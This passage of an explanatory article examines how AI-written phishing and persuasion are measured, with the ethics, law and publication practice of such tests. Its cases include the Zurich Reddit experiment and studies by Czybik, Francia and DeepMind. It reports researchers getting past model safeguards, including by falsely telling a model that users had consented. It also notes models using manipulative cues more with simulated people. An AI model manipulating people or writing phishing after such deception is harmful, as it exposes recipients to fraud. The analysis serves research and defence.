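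The test had biases in both directions. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days, so Heiding and Lermen think they may have been more cautious than usual. But the journalists picked the nine most persuasive of several dozen emails, as a criminal might, so the result is a better guide to how well a careful attacker would do than to how well an average AI-written email would.

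Only five of the nine emails got any clicks, and the study was not designed to compare the chatbots that wrote them. It shows that AI-written emails can get older people to click, but it doesn't show that AI makes the emails more effective, because it included no emails written by people.

### What people say they would do

Stated intentions are further from harm than clicks are. In the disclosed survey by Francia and colleagues, workers said they would open the link in 36.9% of ratings, while 10.4% of the personalised AI emails delivered in Braunschweig got a click. The people and emails differed, so the gap doesn't measure how much stated intentions overstate clicking. One likely cause of the gap is that the survey offered no option to ignore an email, whereas about 65% of emails went unopened in the university campaigns that tracked opening.

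Comparisons between messages may carry over better than the rates themselves. In the survey, the most detailed emails were about 1.35 times as effective as the least detailed. In Braunschweig, personalised emails were 1.5 to 1.8 times as effective as generic ones among people with public profiles. The effect had the same direction and roughly the same size in both studies, though two studies with different emails aren't enough to establish a rule.

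Pledges have a similar weakness, since signing a petition costs no money. In Google DeepMind's experiment, about 40% of people who discussed public policy with an AI signed a petition, but only 15% donated their bonus. In the finance conversations, though, fewer people took the easier action. Only 20% asked for an adviser, while 62% invested their bonus, probably because they hoped to gain from it. Reducing the pledge rate by a fixed percentage therefore won't reliably predict how many people will pay.

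Surveys after a test can also mislead because the people who answer may differ from those who don't. In *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018), researchers sent phishing emails to 1,350 students, and 55% clicked. Nearly half of the clickers answered the survey afterwards, compared with just over a quarter of those who opened the email without clicking, so about 70% of respondents had clicked. The survey alone would have overestimated the click rate by about 15 points.

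### AI judges and simulated recipients

Some researchers replace human participants with AI, which is cheap and exposes nobody to deception. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) had three LLMs rate about 18,000 AI-written emails and compared them with about 4,000 real phishing emails. The AI-written emails scored higher for personalisation and believability. In a smaller user study, people also rated them above the real ones on eight qualities and found them less suspicious.

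This agreement is encouraging, but the AI judges and the people were both rating emails meant for someone else. The researchers sent none of the emails to the 200 social media users whose posts they drew on. Each email named between 17 and 50 people, places and other things. Usually only one or two of these came from the user's own posts, and the model had invented most of the rest. The recipient would spot an invented friend at once, but an outside reader, human or AI, can't. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, where workers read emails about their own jobs, wrong details were a common reason for suspicion. AI judges may therefore overrate heavily personalised emails in particular.

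An LLM can also play the recipient and decide whether to comply. But it has no unpaid invoices, no missed calls and no money to lose, so it lacks much of what makes a message fit a real person's situation. In Google DeepMind's experiment, the model also used manipulative cues far more often with simulated people than with real ones. A test with simulated recipients can therefore misrepresent both how an AI tries to persuade people and whether it succeeds.

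Researchers could check both substitutes against messages whose human click rates they already know. The number of messages again limits this check. A study would need about 30 messages for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between the AI's predictions and the real click rates, and about 85 for the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. The messages should also be newer than the AI's training data, so that the data can't include the results.

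### What the loss figures attribute to AI

Official loss figures are based on people who have lost money, rather than on clicks or pledges. The *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, is the first in the series to count losses linked to AI. According to PPC Land, 22,364 complaints referred to AI, with losses of more than $893 million. That is 2.2% of all 1,008,597 complaints and 4.3% of the $20.877 billion in total losses.

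AI scams look unusually costly on these figures, at about $40,000 per complaint compared with $21,000 overall. Much of the difference probably comes from the type of crime. Shadow AI Watch reports that investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-linked losses, and these tend to be expensive with or without AI.

The FBI identifies these complaints from victims' descriptions and keywords, and it told The Register, a technology news site, that the true number could be higher. A victim who received a fluent AI-written email has no reason to mention AI. Some complaints may also be counted wrongly, because someone who lost money in a fake "AI trading" scheme might mention AI even if people wrote every message. The count can also include complaints about cloned voices or fake videos.

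Even a perfect count of AI-written scams would not show how much AI added to losses. Suppose AI wrote every message behind the $893 million, and human-written messages would have brought in 90% as much. AI would then have added about $89 million to losses. To estimate this difference, researchers need a comparison like the ones between AI and human writers, but with real money at stake.

Trends over time don't provide that comparison. Total reported losses rose by 26% in 2025, when criminals used AI more widely, but most online fraud goes unreported. TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) compares an estimate of $150 billion a year with the FBI's figure. If the true total had been $150 billion in both years, a rise in the share reported from 11% to 14% would explain the whole increase. Nobody knows the true total well enough to rule this out. Fortune's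 *What a fool I was* (2026) puts reported scam losses at $15.9 billion and mentions estimates of more than $500 billion.

The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, counted 3.8 million phishing attacks in 2025, barely more than the 3.76 million it counted in 2024 (*Phishing Activity Trends Report*). If AI makes phishing much cheaper, one would expect a larger rise. However, email systems increasingly stop users from forwarding phishing emails to the group, so its count may miss a growing share of attacks. Criminals may also have used AI to make better attacks instead of more of them.

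The FBI's figures by type of crime are more useful for judging phishing tests than its AI figures. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that phishing and spoofing are among the most common complaints, but they are not among the ten costliest types of crime listed by IC3. Investment scams come first with $8.6 billion, followed by business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate colleagues or suppliers to redirect payments, with $3 billion. Some of these crimes begin with a phishing email, and the FBI may record the loss under the later crime. Still, many of the largest losses come from scams that build trust over days or weeks. A test that ends with a click doesn't measure that stage, so the experiments with longer conversations may be more relevant to large losses, even though they involve less money.

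AI companies can see someone using a model to draft scam messages, but usually not whether a victim paid. Anthropic told Reuters that it had banned scammers who tried to use Claude for phishing, and Heiding and Lermen cite OpenAI's report that it had disrupted more than forty malicious networks. These reports confirm that criminals use the models, but they don't measure victims' losses.

If an AI company cut off some scam operations and police or banks could trace payments to them, researchers could match the two sets of records and compare the scam operations' income before and after the cutoff with that of similar operations that kept access. This would measure money lost instead of links clicked, but the comparison would be imperfect because a banned group can switch to another model within hours.

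## What may be tested on people, and what may be published

People who know that a message is a test won't react as they would to a real one, but if they aren't told, they can't refuse to take part. This problem affects most research that deceives people, but it is more serious in studies of triggers, because researchers can't test fear, for example, without frightening someone.

In a field experiment by Baillon and colleagues, cited by Czybik and colleagues, people clicked on more phishing emails when nobody had warned them. A study that warns people will therefore underestimate how many would fall for a real attack. Warnings do less damage to a comparison between two messages, provided they lower both click rates in the same proportion. Suppose two messages would get clicks from 10% and 12% of unwarned people, and a warning halves both rates. The second message still has 1.2 times the click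 rate of the first, but detecting the difference takes about 8,150 people per group instead of 3,840. The damage is greater if the warning affects one trigger more than another, for instance by making people especially suspicious of deadlines.

### The arguments over consent

Researchers usually draw on two American documents when they argue about what may be tested on people and what may be published. The Belmont Report, which a national commission published in 1979, sets out three principles for research on people. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves whether to take part. Beneficence means keeping harm low and benefits high, and justice means sharing the harms and benefits fairly. The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, applies these principles to computer research and adds a fourth, respect for law and the public interest.

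Supporters of undisclosed field tests appeal mainly to beneficence and the public interest. They argue that criminals send phishing messages without asking for consent. UC Santa Cruz's *Phishing attacks targeting UCSC employees and students* reported that real phishing had compromised more than 300 accounts within weeks. Supporters also argue that clicking a harmless link takes the recipient a few seconds, while the results may help protect thousands of people. American rules for federally funded research accept this reasoning within limits. A review board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver doesn't harm people's rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must also explain the study to participants afterwards.

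Opponents reply that respect for persons doesn't depend on harm. Someone who would have refused has still served another person's purpose without agreeing to it. Researchers also have an interest in finding the risk minimal and the alternatives impracticable, since both findings let the study go ahead. Testing employees also raises a problem of justice. They are convenient to test because the employer has their addresses and they can't easily leave, but researchers elsewhere may gain more from the results than they do.

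Researchers can compromise by asking people to agree to receive a few deceptive messages at unannounced times over the coming year. This preserves most of the surprise and gives people a real choice. However, volunteers may be more careful, or more curious about fraud, than people who decline.

### Four ways to run a test

| Study | What people knew or agreed to | What the design protected | What it gave up |
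|---|---|---|---|
| Czybik and colleagues | Staff knew that compulsory phishing training was coming | The anonymity of people who clicked | Unwarned behaviour and individual withdrawal |
| Francia and colleagues | Workers agreed to rate simulated messages | Workplaces, from deceptive emails | Real clicks |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Paid participants believed that invented charities and products were real | Participants, from real losses | Harmful outcomes, and behaviour when people can check claims |
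| Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues | Targets knew nothing, while separate raters gave consent | Targets, from deception | Whether the targets would have believed the emails |

Czybik and colleagues worked within a university's existing training programme. Neither the university nor their own institute had an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that checks research on people before it starts. The researchers instead got approval from data protection officers, the university administration and the personnel council, an elected body that represents staff. The council accepted that nobody could opt out. Staff received a notice beforehand and an explanation afterwards. The researchers also read every email and removed four unsuitable ones.

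The researchers justify the lack of individual consent partly on the grounds that the university would have sent generic phishing emails anyway. That is a good defence of the generic emails but a weaker one of the personalised emails, for which AI models also compiled profiles of employees from the web. An employee can know that phishing training is coming without knowing about the profile. Elected representatives offer employees more protection than a manager's permission does, but they can't consent for someone who objects.

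The council also insisted that nobody be able to link a click to a person, so that managers couldn't punish anyone. The researchers therefore couldn't find and delete the data of someone who wanted to withdraw. They describe this as a compromise for their setting and warn against treating it as a template. A button on the page that opens after a click could delete the record of that click without revealing a name, but only people who had clicked would see it. If a tenth of those who clicked on the personalised LLM emails pressed the button, the measured click rate would fall from 10.4% to 9.4%.

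Francia and colleagues avoided most of these problems by telling participants everything in advance. An IRB approved the study, and workers accepted a consent page, received $5 and could stop at any time. Nobody was misled, so no debriefing was needed. But the study also involved coworkers who had not agreed to it. Each worker gave a coworker's first name and described a shared project, and the survey sent both to OpenAI, whose monitoring logs may keep such data for up to 30 days. The researchers limited this risk by asking for first names only and nothing confidential. They did not screen the AI's emails before participants saw them.

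Akbulut and colleagues wanted to see people give up money, so they needed some deception. They argue that causing real harm in an experiment is indefensible, so they invented the charities, funds and supplements. Participants couldn't look up the charities because the study prevented them from leaving the browser window. Afterwards, they watched a video, read an explanation and took a compulsory quiz. An internal Google DeepMind board chaired by independent academics supervised the work.

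The quiz is a good idea, because people often skim a written debriefing, but it can't undo everything. A changed opinion about the supplements hardly matters once people know they were fictional. But the policies were real, and learning that a charity doesn't exist won't necessarily restore someone's earlier view of farm subsidies. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, 60% of the effect of a slanted conversation remained three weeks later. The design also makes the results harder to apply outside the laboratory, where people can look up a suspicious claim but may have much more to lose.

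In their May 2026 study, Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that sending their emails to the people they targeted would have been the strongest test, but they rejected it on ethical grounds. An IRB approved their study of separate, consenting raters, who saw only screenshots without names or working links. They explain their choices using three of the four Menlo principles: respect for persons, beneficence, and respect for law and the public interest. They don't discuss the fourth, justice, which the 200 targeted Instagram users might have most reason to invoke. Those users received no deceptive emails, but AI models analysed their photographs, interests and relationships without their knowledge, and they gained nothing directly from it.

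Whether public posts are fair material for research is disputed. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a paper that its authors withdrew after it distressed the online community they had studied. It also cites a 2021 finding that, of the Reddit studies examined, only 13.9% mentioned ethics review or a related term.

### A bonus, an Ebola case and invented witnesses

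In December 2020, the web company GoDaddy sent its staff a phishing test, an email about a $650 holiday bonus that asked for personal details by a deadline. According to The Hill's *GoDaddy uses fake holiday bonus notification to test employees on email phishing*, employees had already heard that they would get no bonus that year. Business Insider reported that about 500 clicked and that the company invited those who failed the test to retake its security training. GoDaddy apologised and told AFP, in a report carried by NDTV, that the test resembled real attacks but that the company needed to be more sensitive.

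In August 2024, the University of California, Santa Cruz sent a test phishing email reporting a case of Ebola on campus. The university had to assure people in *Phishing email with misleading health information* (2024) that there were no cases, and explained that the test was meant to prepare them for phishing that uses false health information. ITPro's *How not to conduct cyber awareness training* reported panic on campus. Nine days after the test, Hughey wrote to university staff in *Update on phishing scams and cybersecurity* (2024) that the simulation had copied a real incident but caused "unnecessary concern", and that the security team was reviewing its procedures.

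The third case was a University of Zurich study. Over several months, the researchers posted more than a thousand AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. They did not tell the users, the volunteer moderators or Reddit. Some accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers also used another AI model to infer users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. The users found out from the moderators in April 2025.

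The researchers said that labelling the comments as AI-written would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had checked each comment for harmful content. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that they acknowledged breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

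The researchers were right that labelling every comment would have changed the experiment, but they could still have asked the moderators, who could have approved the study without revealing which comments were part of it. The moderators say they have helped other researchers who approached them first, and that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That method deceives nobody, although it can't show whether the person who asked the question would have changed their mind.

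The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers in advance to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The advice was not binding, and Retraction Watch reported that the researchers did not follow it. The moderators also complained that the researchers had switched to personalised comments without a new ethics review, according to The Decoder. The lead researcher received a formal warning, Reddit threatened legal action, and the university promised stricter reviews and consultation with online communities.

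The invented identities made the study less informative as well as less ethical. If a reader changes their mind after an argument from a supposed rape survivor, the false testimony may have persuaded them more than the argument did. Having the AI argue without a made-up identity would have been a better test of the model's ability and would have deceived people less.

### Which triggers do damage

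None of these three tests is known to have cost anyone money. The distress came mostly from the stories they used. GoDaddy's email offered money to people who had just learned they wouldn't get any, and Santa Cruz's made people fear for their health. Urgency seems to have mattered less. GoDaddy's email set a deadline and warned people they could miss out, but Cloud Security Alliance's *Lessons Learned from GoDaddy’s Email Phishing Simulation Debacle* says the promised bonus drew the most criticism. A deadline for completing a timesheet would probably have done no more than annoy people.

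Three cases are too few to rank triggers by the distress they cause, especially since tests that upset nobody don't make the news. They do suggest that the risk depends on what the recipient stands to lose or hopes to gain. A message that hints at an unspecified change may be harmless in one office but cruel in another where people expect redundancies. A message that fits people's circumstances well can increase the risk, because it is more likely to touch on something they already worry about.

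Testing authority carries a different risk, because people who learn that their university sends false health alerts have a reason to doubt its next real one. That doubt could do more harm than a successful phishing email. The Reddit experiment may have similarly damaged trust between strangers. Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't.

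GoDaddy and Santa Cruz both defended their stories as realistic. Realism is a reason to teach people about such attacks, but they can be taught without a surprise test. An organisation can show staff a labelled example, and a researcher can include it in a disclosed survey. These methods don't show how many people would click on the cruellest messages in real life. Field tests that exclude those messages may therefore understate what an unscrupulous criminal can achieve.

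### Who has to ask permission

The same email can be a security test, a research project or a commercial experiment, and different rules apply to each. In authorised security testing, an employer permits someone to test its staff and systems. Permission protects the tester from being accused of attacking the company, but it doesn't make every story in a test email acceptable, as the tests authorised by GoDaddy and Santa Cruz show.

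Research usually needs some form of ethics review, though some reviews are stronger than others. Czybik and colleagues had no institutional review board, but they needed the consent of several bodies that could have stopped them. The Zurich researchers had an ethics committee whose advice they could ignore. Whether a reviewing body can stop a study probably matters more for protecting people than what it is called.

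Commercial tests on the public often have no ethics review. A shop can show half its customers a countdown clock, and a companion app can try several replies to a user's goodbye, without telling anyone they are in an experiment. American consent rules apply mainly to research that federal agencies fund or conduct, and to some research for regulated products. A company can keep the results private, so outsiders may never learn that a tactic works or that it upset people.

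These categories overlap when a security company such as Pistachio analyses its customers' tests. An employer may be allowed to test its staff as part of their training, but that doesn't obviously allow a supplier to use their clicks in its publicity. Publishing only totals doesn't identify anyone, but the employees might still reasonably expect to be told that their results are being used.

### What the law prohibits

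The EU's AI Act covers commercial manipulation by AI directly. Under the text that the EU adopted in 2024, Article 5 prohibits supplying or using an AI system if all of the following are true:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
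- That decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

A separate clause prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. These prohibitions have applied since February 2025. According to the Act's preamble, they can apply even if a company did not intend the harm, but lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, harm is more significant when it is severe, widespread or hard to reverse, or when it affects vulnerable people.

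The last condition excludes most of the tests discussed here. An AI-written phishing simulation may deceive someone into clicking, but a click that leads to a harmless page isn't significant harm. An AI that talks a pensioner out of their savings could meet every condition. The companion apps are harder to classify, because keeping someone in a conversation for another 98 seconds does little harm once but might do a lot if it happens every evening.

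Akbulut and colleagues measured milder outcomes than the Act requires, partly because an ethical experiment can't cause significant harm and partly because small harms to individuals can add up across a society. A regulator therefore can't expect a laboratory study to reproduce what Article 5 prohibits, and has to extrapolate from small losses or wait for evidence from real victims.

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so labelling a test as research does not automatically exempt it. The Act's exemption for testing before a product's release does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Article 50 also requires providers to design systems so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious.

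Several older laws apply without proof of significant harm:

- **Data protection.** Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), public information about a person is still personal data. Researchers need a legal basis for using it, but this doesn't have to be consent, which employees can rarely refuse freely. The law gives extra protection to data about ethnicity and political opinions. Swiss law also treats both as sensitive, and the Zurich researchers used AI to infer both.
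- **Consumer protection.** EU law bans traders from falsely claiming that an offer is available only for a very limited time in order to rush a customer. A shop that invents a deadline can therefore break the law even if the customer is happy with the purchase.
- **Fraud.** In England, a person can commit fraud by dishonestly making a false statement in order to gain money or cause a loss, even if nobody is deceived. An authorised tester who takes nothing lacks that intention. Storing people's real passwords or using someone else's systems without permission could still break other laws.

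AI companies add their own rules. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all prohibit using their models for phishing or fraud, though Google's policy allows exceptions on scientific and educational grounds. A model can't easily verify that an exception applies. According to 404 Media, the Zurich researchers told one model that the Reddit users had given informed consent, which was false. Usage rules also do little to restrain someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

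### What to publish

After a test, researchers must decide which details to publish. Defenders mostly need to know how the versions of a message differed, how many people received each one, how many clicked and how many reported it. This information is of little use to a criminal, who still has to write the messages. Finished emails, working prompts and automated tools save a criminal much more effort.

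Simple counts can be valuable to publish. Czybik and colleagues reported the number of clicks in each subgroup of the Braunschweig experiment, so readers can work out, without seeing the emails, that the paper's headline figure overstates the effect of personalisation.

However, readers can't find every problem from counts alone. They could not have told that the early comparison between GPT-4 and human rules was unfair without knowing that only one of the two emails named the university. If researchers withhold the messages, they should at least describe every difference in sender, story and request. They can also give other researchers access to the full texts under an agreement.

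Czybik and colleagues withheld their data and the code that turns an email address into a personalised phishing email. They will share the code with security institutions and researchers after an ethics review. But they published their prompts and describe the method as straightforward to implement, so withholding the code probably delays a competent attacker only slightly, though it may stop a less skilled one.

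Francia and colleagues withheld participants' details and the original messages. They published their prompt without personal information and promised to release the analysis code and anonymised ratings. The code and ratings should let others check the statistics, but not whether the AI's emails differed in ways the researchers missed. Akbulut and colleagues published their testing materials, which carry less risk because the charities and products are fictional.

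Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues reported their methods to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic so that the companies could improve their safeguards. They also published a general account of how they got past those safeguards. Publication informs independent researchers and developers of other models, whom a private report would not reach, but it also informs criminals. A reasonable compromise is to tell the companies first, then publish how often the safeguards failed and what kind of weakness was responsible, but not the wording that exploits it.

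The Zurich study should not have taken place, and the moderators wanted it to remain unpublished. The university at first argued that the findings were important, the risks minimal and suppression disproportionate. The researchers eventually decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Publishing would have given the public something in return for the deception, but it would also have rewarded the researchers for ignoring the rules. Discarding the results is the better deterrent, particularly when researchers had received advice that would have prevented the problem.

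### Where agreement ends

Few people on either side would object to a test if the testers take no money or passwords, use as little personal data as possible and tell people the truth soon afterwards. Having an independent reviewer read the messages beforehand also has broad support. The GoDaddy and Santa Cruz apologies suggest that even organisations that run such tests now see limits on using pay or illness as bait. Researchers generally accept that they should not publish private data or a ready-made tool for attacking people.

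The main dispute is whether a representative can consent on behalf of everyone else. A personnel council can negotiate safeguards that no single employee could obtain, but the agreement still binds employees who object. Reddit's moderators could have approved or refused the Zurich study, but they had no clear mandate to consent for every user.

People also disagree about what should happen to someone who clicks. Security teams want to identify repeat clickers and give them more training, while the Braunschweig council refused to let anyone link clicks to names. Full anonymity protects employees from punishment but prevents researchers from following the same person over time or deleting that person's data on request.
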